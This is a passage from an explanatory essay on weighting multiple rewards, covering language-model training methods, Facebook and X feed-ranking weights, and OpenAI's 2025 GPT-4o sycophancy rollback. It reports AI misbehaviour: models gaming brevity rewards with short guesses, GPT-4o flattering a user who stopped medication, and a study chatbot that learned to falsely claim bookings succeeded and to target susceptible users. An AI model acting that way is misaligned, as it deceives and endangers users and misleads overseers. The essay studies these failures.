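Separate normalisation also doesn't tell the model which reward matters most. A group of four answers shows why, with one correct but long answer, two short but wrong answers, and one that is neither correct nor short:

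| Answer | Advantage when the rewards are added first | Advantage with separate normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, long | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Wrong, short | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Wrong, short | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Wrong, long | −1.50 | −1.37 |

Separate normalisation gives the correct answer a larger advantage than either short wrong answer because correctness is rarer in this group. But the two short wrong answers have a combined advantage of 0.73, so training still pushes harder towards guessing. Li and colleagues prove that when no answer earns both rewards and at least one earns neither, the more common kind of success in the group gets the larger total advantage.

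MO-GRPO normalises each reward separately but lacks GDPO's final rescaling. With the brevity reward, it did no better than the plain sum, scoring 0.217 on the 4-billion-parameter model. GDPO did better in Yuan and colleagues' maths experiment. With equal weights, it raised accuracy from 37.53 to 52.54, which is still below the 55.92 the model scored before training. Adding AMRP's adaptive weights to GDPO raised accuracy to 57.24.

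The outcomes may differ because of how often an answer can earn both rewards. Liu and colleagues allowed 4,000 tokens, which is enough to solve many problems, whereas Li and colleagues allowed only 200. Li and colleagues calculated that, if careful reasoning succeeds 90% of the time, separate normalisation leads to guessing when the chance of earning both rewards is below 18%. Above 18%, the result depends on the model's starting behaviour. Designers can therefore reduce the danger by choosing an auxiliary target that most good answers can meet.

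### Crediting the right part of an answer

All of these methods give every token in an answer the same advantage, which can reward a mistake. Suppose a model writes a well-formatted database query that selects the wrong column. If the format reward contributes +0.5 and the correctness reward −0.4, every token gets an advantage of +0.1, including the name of the wrong column.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, use the information behind each reward to find the tokens that reward concerns. Their method, MRTPO, runs the finished answer through the model twice, once with that information in the prompt (a correct query, for the correctness reward) and once without it. Tokens whose predicted probabilities change most between the two runs get a larger share of the reward's advantage, while the answer's total credit stays the same.

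In the example, suppose half of each reward's advantage is distributed by relevance and the other half evenly across tokens. If the column name is four times as relevant to correctness as the average token, its weight for that reward is 0.5 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.5. If it is irrelevant to format, its weight for that reward is 0.5. The wrong column name then has a combined advantage of 0.5 × 0.5 − 2.5 × 0.4 = −0.75, so training makes it less likely.

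On database queries, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 70.9% accuracy with GRPO, 71.6% with GDPO and 73.2% with MRTPO. Zhai and colleagues found similarly modest gains in following detailed instructions and in tool calling. Because MRTPO leaves an answer's total credit unchanged, it does not by itself stop a short guess from earning a brevity reward. It could help alongside gating, which controls whether an answer gets the credit.

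### Choosing which reward comes first

Gating requires a primary reward. The choice is obvious in maths or programming, but Li and colleagues also propose an automatic method. They train a copy of the model on each reward alone for 300 steps and measure how far each copy's answers move from the original model's. The reward that causes the least movement becomes the primary one, because shortcuts such as nine-token guesses are very unlike the original answers. This method picked correctness in every test, and the auxiliary rewards caused between 2.8 and 23 times as much movement. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a reward that causes little movement can still be a poor measure of the real goal.

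The evidence for gating is good within a narrow range. Li and colleagues' study is a preprint, its largest model has 30 billion parameters, and its auxiliary rewards were synthetic. No developer would deliberately reward negative answers, as the study did, although its length target is realistic. There is broader evidence for the failure, since Yuan and colleagues and Liu and colleagues also saw accuracy fall as easier rewards rose, in experiments with different data and much longer answers.

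Gating also doesn't help when two goals are equally important. A medical chatbot needs to be both accurate and safe, but if it had to meet one goal before being rewarded for the other, it would get no reward for improving on the second whenever it failed the first. Adaptive weights can handle several equal goals, but they depend on how hard each reward is to earn, which may have little to do with how important the goal is.

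## What did weighted engagement do on Facebook and Twitter?

The effects of rewards are harder to isolate on a social network than in a language model, because researchers can't run two copies of the network that differ only in their rewards, as they can with a model. Most of what outsiders know about the effects of Facebook's weights comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, gave to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and that newspapers reported on in 2021. For Twitter, now X, academics have collected their own evidence, some of it from randomised experiments.

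### Five likes for an angry face

Facebook introduced five emoji reactions in 2016: love, haha, wow, sad and angry. From 2017 its ranking formula counted each as five likes, according to the Washington Post report *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021). The engineers reasoned that choosing an emoji takes an extra step and so shows that a post made a stronger impression. People were also posting and talking less on Facebook, and posts that drew many reactions tended to keep them engaged.

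The weight was a proxy for the strength of a feeling, whether pleasant or unpleasant. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, once encouraged people to use the angry reaction to show they disliked something, although doing so made Facebook show similar posts more often. One employee warned that favouring "controversial" posts could lead to more spam, abuse and clickbait.

### The 2018 change

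In January 2018 Facebook reorganised its News Feed around a new metric, "Meaningful Social Interactions" (MSI). Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal report, give the points that each interaction earned:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

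Facebook then multiplied the points by factors that depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

Zuckerberg said the aim was to strengthen bonds between people and improve their well-being. He cited research suggesting that passively watching videos was worse for people than interacting with others, and he expected time spent on Facebook to fall. The internal documents show a second motive, which was that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017 and staff feared people might eventually stop using Facebook. Apart from the multipliers for friends and groups, the points measured how much people interacted, not whether it did them any good.

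Time spent on the platform did fall. In tests in August 2018, the change slowed the decline in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. According to one memo, users found posts shared by close connections more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances. But data scientists surveyed users repeatedly that summer, and many felt that the quality of their feeds had declined.

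### How publishers and parties responded

In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the new ranking rewarded divisive posts. His example was a BuzzFeed list of things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying, which had 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments. If every comment had counted as significant, they alone would have earned as many points as 480,000 likes, before any multipliers. Many of the comments came from people attacking BuzzFeed for publishing the list or arguing with one another about race.

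Peretti wrote that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform", and that junk science and gross images also did well. He had a business reason to complain, since BuzzFeed's traffic fell 13% in the first half of 2018.

Political parties told Facebook similar things. In an April 2019 report on a research trip to Europe, Facebook researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated that the party's posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the change. Parties in Spain told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Polish parties described the result as a "social civil war" online, according to another Washington Post report, carried by Stars and Stripes (2021). The researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India, and some European parties said they had even changed their policy positions to do better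 on Facebook.

Publishers and parties in several countries described the incentive independently, which is good evidence that producers noticed it. Their statements are weaker evidence of how large it was, because a party that has become more aggressive has reason to blame an algorithm, and other events also made politics angrier. For instance, Hagey and Horwitz cite a 43% rise in insults and threats on Spanish political pages, but the 15 months it covers followed the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017.

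It is also unclear which parties gained. Republican leaders complained to Facebook in June 2018, and Brad Parscale, Donald Trump's digital strategist, saw the emphasis on "healthy" content as a cover for reducing the spread of conservative videos. Yet a study of local party pages, described in Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*, found that engagement with Republican pages had risen on Facebook by autumn 2018 but not on Twitter. Kevin Reuning, who announced the findings, noted that nobody could identify the cause without access to the algorithm.

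### Anger, reshares and runaway scores

In 2019 Facebook's data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on low-quality news, political and health misinformation, and toxic political posts. Anger was still the rarest reaction. A 2020 document counted 429 million angry reactions a week, compared with 11 billion loves and 63 billion likes. At five points each, those angry reactions would add up to 2.1 billion points, about 3% of the points from likes. They still mattered because they were concentrated on a small set of posts, where they could decide the ranking.

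Reshares were a second problem. Internal memos described misinformation, toxicity and violent content as "inordinately prevalent" among them. Part of the formula, called downstream MSI, raised a post's score if the model predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it. A post could therefore rise in someone's feed because of other people's predicted reactions.

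Facebook tried to offset such effects with demotions, which cut the score of a suspect post, often by half. The average post scored a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few reached a billion. Halving a score of a billion would still leave the post at the top of any feed. Facebook could also give a live video up to 600 times the normal weight until January 2021, when it capped the multiplier at 60 after the riot at the US Capitol. A comment containing only a full stop counted as much as 15 likes until Facebook stopped counting such comments in 2020.

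### How the angry reaction lost its weight

| Date | Decision | Value of an angry reaction, in likes |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | All reactions get the same high weight | 5 |
| 2018 | First cut, again for all reactions | 4 |
| 2019 | Staff propose lower weights for some reactions, but Facebook rejects a worldwide change | 4 |
| 2020 | Second cut for all reactions | 1.5 |
| September 2020 | Anger no longer counts, while love and sad rise to 2 | 0 |

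The delay was partly a matter of principle, because treating anger differently from love meant that Facebook would be judging its users' emotions. Some employees also pointed out that protest movements against corrupt governments may depend on angry posts. A staff member later wrote that "the voice of caution" had prevailed in 2019. But keeping the weights equal was also a judgement, since it gave anger as much influence per click as love. Further research helped settle the matter by showing that users consistently disliked getting angry reactions to their own posts.

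After Facebook cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero, company data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence, while their activity on Facebook did not change. Merrill and Oremus give no figures for these reductions. Facebook adjusted other signals at about the same time, so the change to the angry reaction may not account for all of the improvement. Still, the unchanged activity suggests that rewarding angry reactions had added little or nothing to engagement.

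Downstream MSI was harder to remove. Early tests showed that reducing it for political and health posts limited the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. When staff proposed extending it, Zuckerberg was open to a test but, according to a colleague's notes, would not launch the change if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact". This meant judging a correction to a disputed metric by that same metric. Preventing hostile comment threads would lower MSI even if nobody missed them.

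In one disclosed plan, Facebook staff wanted to remove the downstream-share term for all content, because a partial fix depended on a classifier that missed too many political posts in countries at risk of violence or unrest. They intended to judge the change by its effect on misinformation and inflammatory content, but also on MSI and the number of sessions (times people open Facebook).

### Demoting posts that are "bad for the world"

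Facebook made another decision based on sessions in 2020. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) describes experiments called "P(Bad for the World)". Facebook asked users whether posts were good or bad for the world, and found that they were more likely to call a post bad if it had a large audience. A team then trained a model to predict these answers and used it to move posts down the feed when it predicted users would call them bad.

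The first version reduced the visibility of objectionable posts, but people opened Facebook less often. An internal summary called the results good except for the drop in sessions, which "motivated us to try a different approach". The second version demoted more posts, but less strongly. It left more objectionable material in people's feeds but did not reduce sessions or time spent, and Facebook approved it.

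In effect, the team treated sessions as a constraint and reduced harmful posts only as far as that constraint allowed. Roose and colleagues don't report the size of the drop in sessions, so outsiders can't calculate how many sessions Facebook was unwilling to lose for each harmful post it removed. In 2018, Zuckerberg had said that a fall in time spent was acceptable if it made the feed better. A Facebook spokesman, Joe Osborne, told the newspaper that the company never bases a News Feed decision solely on time spent, and that the employees who had spoken to reporters had no authority over such decisions.

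Facebook briefly gave more weight to its secret quality scores for news publishers in November 2020. Zuckerberg agreed to the change a few days after the US election, as false claims of fraud spread. It made CNN, the New York Times and NPR more visible, and highly partisan pages on the left and right less visible. Some employees wanted to keep the "nicer news feed", but Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of integrity, said Facebook had always meant the change to be temporary.

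### Facebook's reply

In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Clegg (2021), Facebook's head of global affairs, denied that the company ignores inconvenient research. He argued that journalists had quoted selectively and that some fixes do more harm than good. A memo to staff, *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, defended the 2018 change as based on research on well-being. It added that American polarisation began to rise decades before social media existed, and that polarisation had fallen in several countries where people use social media heavily. The memo also compared the emergency measures of 2020, which had limited many harmless posts, to closing every road in a town because of a threat in one neighbourhood.

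The history of polarisation is a strong argument against the claim that Facebook is its main cause, but not against the narrower claim that the 2018 points gave publishers and parties a reason to provoke arguments. Clegg is right that a few memos can't show how often executives accepted their researchers' advice, and Facebook did adopt several of the proposed changes, some of them years late.

The documents are most reliable on the weights and on who decided what. Facebook confirmed to the Washington Post, for example, that the angry reaction still had a weight of zero in 2021. Their evidence on effects is harder to assess. Some of the internal results probably came from A/B tests, but the newspaper reports contain no sample sizes or margins of error. None of them measures whether the weights changed people's political attitudes.

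### An audit of Twitter's ranking

Smitha Milli, who also led the study of weights for Facebook links, tested Twitter's ranking with Carroll and other colleagues, without the company's help. They recruited 806 American users in February 2023 for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), which *PNAS Nexus* published in 2025. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and the team also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which list each came from.

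The table shows how much the algorithm's tweets differed from the chronological ones, in standard deviations of the chronological tweets. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 is a medium one.

| Rating | All tweets | Political tweets only |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

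The algorithm's selection also contained more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (+0.24) and made readers feel worse about those opponents (−0.17). Readers felt slightly happier too (+0.12), so the algorithm favoured emotional tweets in general, especially angry ones.

Twitter's own A/B tests had shown that people spend more time on the platform with the algorithm than with a chronological feed, so on political tweets, people's behaviour conflicted with their stated wishes. Because the audit compares two complete ways of building a feed, it cannot show which of the roughly ten behaviours that Twitter predicted was responsible, or whether changing the weights alone would have fixed the problem.

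### What ranking by stated preference gained and cost

Milli and colleagues re-ranked each person's 20 or so tweets by whether that person wanted to see more like them, scoring each tweet 1 for yes, 0 for indifferent and −1 for no. The ten highest-scoring tweets formed a new feed, which contained less anger and partisanship than Twitter's selection and made readers happier.

The feed ranked by survey answers was less partisan than Twitter's mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. It contained less hostility towards the reader's own side, but about as much towards the other side. Readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly between the two feeds. A platform that replaced engagement with survey answers might therefore please its users more while showing them less of what the other side thinks.

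A small change to the aggregation rule avoided much of this. The three-point scale produces many ties, which the team had first broken at random. When they instead broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility towards the other side, such hostility fell sharply and readers did not see more of their own side's content. The new rule gives strict priority to a coarse first goal, the three-point rating, and considers hostility only when ratings tie.

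The team could choose from only 20 tweets per person, about half of them selected for engagement, so it may have had few civil tweets from opponents to offer. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole. They rated each tweet immediately after reading it, so the ratings don't show whether an effect lasts.

### Switching the algorithm on and off

Randomly assigning people to different feeds can test for lasting effects. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta, Facebook's parent company, gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed. According to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, the researchers expected this to reduce polarisation over political issues. The chronological feed reduced engagement and changed the political content people saw, but had no detectable effect on their attitudes.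 Related experiments that limited reshares or demoted like-minded sources also had no detectable effect on attitudes.

Reshares can carry a disproportionate amount of misinformation, as Facebook's researchers reported in the leaked memos, even if removing them from one person's feed for a few months does not change that person's opinions. The experiments also did not change the incentives of publishers and political parties.

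In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation for such null results. In summer 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 X users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the team could study the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

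| Change in feed | Engagement | Conservative views on policy and current news | Partisanship and polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological to algorithmic | +0.14 SD | +0.12 SD | No effect |
| Algorithmic to chronological | −0.06 SD, not significant | No effect | No effect |

People who switched to the algorithm became more likely to follow conservative activists. Those who switched it off kept following the same accounts, which may be why their views did not move back. The algorithm also showed 58% fewer posts from news organisations than the chronological feed, and its average post had nearly five times as many likes.

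Random assignment makes the result in each row of the table trustworthy. The comparison between rows is less certain, because people who had chosen a chronological feed may respond differently from those who had kept the default. Affective polarisation, meaning dislike of the other party's supporters compared with one's own, did not change in either group, although Milli and colleagues had found that tweets the algorithm selected made people think worse of their opponents. These findings are compatible, since a tweet can irritate someone briefly without changing a long-held attitude.

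### Re-ranking hostile posts

Changing what the algorithm promotes may have more effect than turning it off. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested this on X for ten days in summer 2024 for *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; published in *Science* in 2025). A language model checked political posts for eight warning signs, including hostility towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and support for political violence. For one group of users, the team's browser extension moved posts with at least four of these signs down the feed. For another group, it added more of them. Each group had its own control group, and 1,256 people completed the study.

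Seeing fewer such posts made people 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.2 to 4.1. Seeing more made them 2.5 degrees colder. In short surveys inside the feed, the first group reported about five points less anger and the second about five points more, but neither difference was detectable after the experiment.

Piccardi and colleagues found no statistically significant effect on engagement and suggest that any effect would be small, but their figures leave room for doubt. The group that saw fewer hostile posts had a reshare rate of 0.46%, compared with 0.74% in its control group (38% lower), and a like rate of 4.15%, compared with 4.96% (16% lower). These differences may be due to chance, but a platform would want a larger experiment before concluding that the change does not reduce engagement.

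### A six-month test on three platforms

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a much larger test, with 9,386 people on Facebook, X and Reddit from September 2024 to February 2025. An extension either left participants' feeds alone or applied one of five new rankings on all three platforms. One ranking took a post's average score for qualities such as compassion and reasoning and subtracted its average score for qualities such as insult and moral outrage. A second used only the positive qualities. The other three each added one kind of post: news from credible sources, posts that challenge political stereotypes, or posts likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats.

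| Outcome, all five rankings together | Effect |
|---|---|
| Index of affective polarisation | −0.027 SD |
| Gap in warmth between own and other party | −1.5 degrees out of 100 |
| Active time on Facebook | −0.37 minutes a day |
| Active time on Reddit | −0.20 minutes a day |
| Active time on X | +0.32 minutes a day |
| Index of good experiences on social media | −0.038 SD |
| Well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other side, support for partisan violence | No significant effect |

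The fall in polarisation is very small, and the study tested ten main outcomes, which makes it more likely that one would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. The result is more credible because the estimates for all five rankings were in the same direction, and the change in warmth was similar in size to the one Piccardi and colleagues had found. Stray and colleagues compare a change of 1.5 degrees to two and a half years of the long-term rise in American polarisation. Other methods of reducing polarisation have reduced it by an average of 5.4 degrees, but most were single sessions that are hard to repeat for millions of people.

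The extra time people spent on X suggests that its ranking was not Pareto-optimal, since a different ranking reduced polarisation and kept them there longer. But the gain was about 20 seconds a day, and the extension worked only on desktop computers, so the study could not measure any change in time spent on phones. The title of the Ranking Challenge team's summary, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, is too general, because people spent less time on Facebook and Reddit.

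Adding news reduced polarisation more than any other ranking (−0.044 SD), but it also produced the largest decline in users' reported experience (−0.068 SD). The ranking that promoted constructive posts and demoted hostile ones reduced polarisation nearly as much (−0.042 SD) without a significant decline in experience. Users may have found it easier to accept because it only reordered posts, whereas adding news brought in material from accounts they had not chosen to follow.

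## What happened when OpenAI added user approval to ChatGPT's reward?

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. One of the changes was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Three days later the company began withdrawing the update because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) defines sycophancy as inappropriate agreement, which means endorsing a claim, preference or self-assessment that calls for correction, qualification or resistance. Agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) repeats a reported example from the April update. A user wrote that they had stopped taking their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied, "I'm proud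 of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

### What changed in the update

OpenAI had already made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024. For each update, staff often test many small training changes separately, then combine them in one model and evaluate it. The April update combined changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including ones involving user feedback, memory (what ChatGPT retains from a user's earlier conversations) and newer training data.

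OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company has not said what the primary reward measures, how it combines the rewards or what weights it used.

Adding a new reward can weaken the influence of an old one even if the old one's weight stays the same. Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan and, using invented scores, the primary reward gives a frank answer 0.80 and a flattering one 0.70, while the approval reward gives them 0.50 and 0.70. If approval has weight w, the frank answer scores 0.80 + 0.50w and the flattering one 0.70 + 0.70w, so the flattering answer wins once w is above 0.5. At w = 0.4 the frank answer still wins, but its lead has shrunk from 0.10 to 0.02. Another small change in favour of flattery could then reverse the order, even if each change had passed its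 own test.

The new reward may not have been the only cause, or even the main one. OpenAI reports that memory can worsen sycophancy in some cases, although the company had no evidence of a general effect. The system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, also contributed. Interconnects notes that OpenAI changed both the model and this prompt, and Georgetown Law quotes Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, who said the original prompt had unintended effects on behaviour. OpenAI's two accounts of the incident do not compare versions trained with and without the approval reward, which would be the most direct way to separate these causes.

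It is also unclear whether OpenAI had used ratings as a reward before. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, understood the company to be using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward for the first time. But *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first, shorter account, describes learning from these ratings as a normal part of its training. Both could be right if OpenAI had previously used ratings another way, such as to select training examples.

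### What the release checks missed

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, covered maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. The results were generally good, including those for behaviour. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, though the company's written rules for model behaviour, the Model Spec, discourage it and staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI was researching related problems, including emotional reliance on the chatbot, but had not made this work part of the release process.

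The safety tests could block a release, but they concentrated on harm by malicious users, and also covered high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide and health. They could miss a model that encourages bad decisions, because a user who wants such encouragement is not malicious and may not mention suicide or illness. OpenAI also measured hallucination (made-up information) and deception, but mostly to track its overall progress rather than to decide on individual releases.

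Experts also spent time talking to the model, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Some said its behaviour felt slightly off. They did not name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

Finally, OpenAI gave the model to a small number of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it. The metrics in such tests include preferences in side-by-side comparisons, usage patterns, and the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that were also the source of the new reward. A model trained to earn approval should do well in a test that measures approval, whether or not its advice has improved, so the good result was weaker evidence than it appeared. Facebook had a similar problem when it judged changes to its interaction metric by that same metric.

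OpenAI then had to choose between favourable numbers and a vague objection from its testers, who had no measurement to support their concern. Its release process did not formally treat a model's personality as a reason to stop a launch. OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

### The rollback and the promised changes

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
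|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Started releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | Completed the release |
| Sunday 27 April | Concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable and changed the system prompt late that night |
| Monday 28 April | Began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |
| Friday 2 May | Published its detailed account |

OpenAI used the new prompt to reduce the problem quickly while engineers restored the old model gradually to keep the service stable. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the withdrawn model "too sycophant-y and annoying", according to Semafor's *ChatGPT's latest model 'noticeably more sycophantic'* (2025).

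The promise that bears most directly on the April decision is that OpenAI will treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch. It committed to doing so on the basis of indirect measurements or testers' judgement, even when A/B tests look good. It also said that it would:

- add tests for sycophancy to the release process
- sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch
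- give more weight to hands-on testing
- announce even small updates and explain their known limitations

OpenAI also acknowledged that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and said that this use would become a more important part of its safety work. In July 2025, Georgetown Law noted that the company had not published technical details of its fixes or arranged for outsiders to verify them.

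### Should approval be a reward at all?

None of these promises rules out training on approval. In *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem* (2025), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz criticises OpenAI for not renouncing thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward. He would use them only to assess a model. He also thinks OpenAI tests for particular known failures instead of looking for worrying behaviour in general, so a new test for sycophancy may not catch the next problem. But he accepts that the new release rules give hands-on testers a form of veto, which he had wanted.

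He argues in part that ratings favour what suits the typical user, which can differ greatly from what is best on average. Suppose a flattering answer slightly pleases 99 people and leads one to stop taking a necessary medicine. It may get 99 thumbs-up and one thumbs-down, or even 100 thumbs-up if that person is also pleased at the time. The total harm could still be much larger than the benefit.

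Mowshowitz also quotes Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive in 2023. Shear objects that a model that cheats on an approval reward exploits weaknesses in people, rather than weaknesses in the test as it would with a maths reward.

OpenAI argues for keeping the signal because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and because more comprehensive rewards produce better models. Users can notice faults that neither automatic tests nor paid reviewers look for. OpenAI blamed the April failure on too much attention to short-term feedback, and said it would revise how it collects and uses feedback so that long-term satisfaction counts heavily.

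That plan changes the proxy but still relies on users' satisfaction. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) cites research in which optimising for immediate satisfaction damaged long-term trust and could promote dependence. Its method predicts several user behaviours over different periods, so developers can penalise some and reward others. A long-term measure could still miss dependence, because someone who relies too heavily on a chatbot may keep returning to it and report being satisfied.

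Data can partly show how strongly approval favours flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta examined three datasets in which people chose between chatbot answers. An AI grader rated how far each answer agreed with the user. In the table below, the last column is the difference between the two columns before it.

| Dataset | Preferred answer agreed more | Preferred answer agreed less | Gap (percentage points) |
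|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid crowdworkers) | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena (volunteer users) | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

In most of the remaining comparisons, the two answers agreed with the user equally, and the preference for agreement was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. This counts against the simple explanation that people always reward flattery. But the results behind the averages varied widely. When users made invalid claims about morality or their relationships, the gap was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Of the three, Chatbot Arena is probably the closest to ChatGPT's ratings, because its votes come from ordinary users. Even a small average preference for agreement can matter once training optimises for it.

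### Learning which users to manipulate

Before the GPT-4o incident, Williams, Carroll and colleagues had tested a more extreme version of the danger in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained a small chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on positive and negative ratings from users simulated by other language models. After each round of ratings, they updated the chatbot and collected ratings of the new version.

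The experiment had four settings. In one, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and the user could not see the failure. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, modelled on therapy, users wanted support for harmful behaviour such as drug abuse or violence, and the chatbot learned to encourage them. In the other two, it learned to play down the risks of harmful actions and to agree with extreme political views. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the original model had been trained for safety and rarely did these things.

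Williams and colleagues then made only some of the therapy users susceptible. Even when susceptible users were only 2% of the total, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving everyone else appropriate advice. A chatbot that can recognise susceptible users from the conversation can get approval from both groups, whereas one that had to treat everyone alike would get more approval by giving good advice. The initial descriptions hinted that the susceptible users were gullible, but the chatbot also learned to target them without that hint.

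Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. In the therapy setting, adding safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up 75% of the data, although it improved the model's scores on standard tests. The team also used another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the chatbot from lying about successful bookings, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead. Scores on standard sycophancy tests often did not change after training on user feedback, and when 2% of users were susceptible, they matched the original model's scores.

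The study used simulated users, and the researchers chose feedback that rewarded harm. They acknowledge that the setting in which users ask for advice about risky actions was unrealistic. The results therefore show what a model can learn if some users reward harmful answers, not how many people do so. The experiment also gives a reason to doubt average ratings, which would have risen while the chatbot harmed a small group.

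### A live test with stated weights

Experiments on real users are rarer. The closest published parallel to OpenAI's update is a test on Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, reported in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a model to predict whether a user would react to an answer with "Love" (a heart), and used that prediction as a reward. They kept the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3, and varied only the weight on Love. Each version of the chatbot answered at least a million prompts.

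| Weight on Love | Love reactions | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

According to the paper's introduction, training raised Love reactions by up to 28% "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but the helpfulness score of the version with that increase fell by 16%. Safety scores also fell, by similar amounts at both weights. These scores come from reward models, not users.

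Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the model learned to end conversations. The version with the higher weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly for no reason. Both versions trained on Love asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and their tone became more cheerful. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

Only about one answer in a thousand received a heart before the change. A 28% increase therefore adds about 280 hearts per million answers, while the new tone could affect everyone who used the chatbot. The model that predicted hearts was also poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalised justified refusals.

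Han and colleagues defend the signal with data on retention. A user whose share of hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, after adjustment for differences in early use. This is a correlation, and users may return to a chatbot without benefiting from it. Han and colleagues also warn that long-term signals such as retention are much harder to predict from individual answers, which makes OpenAI's plan to favour long-term satisfaction harder to carry out.

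The study is good evidence that even a modest weight on approval can change a model's personality and lower other scores, but it did not measure sycophancy, dependence or manipulation. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when an answer is also very helpful. This is a form of the gating that protected correctness in laboratory experiments.

Another Meta team was more cautious with AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) judged models that predict user reactions unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, and the team connected this with ChatGPT's sycophancy. Users also tended to rate only the final answer and not the useful clarifying questions before it, so the predictor scored long answers higher than questions.

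Nie and colleagues still used predicted thumbs-up as one of several scores for choosing which generated answers became training examples. This gives approval some influence without rewarding the model for it directly throughout reinforcement learning, a compromise between OpenAI's approach and Mowshowitz's. The team did not report a live comparison of the two uses. Their overall goal for the product was still engagement, so limiting the influence of thumbs-up did not remove the incentive to please users.

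### When a reward for one personality spreads

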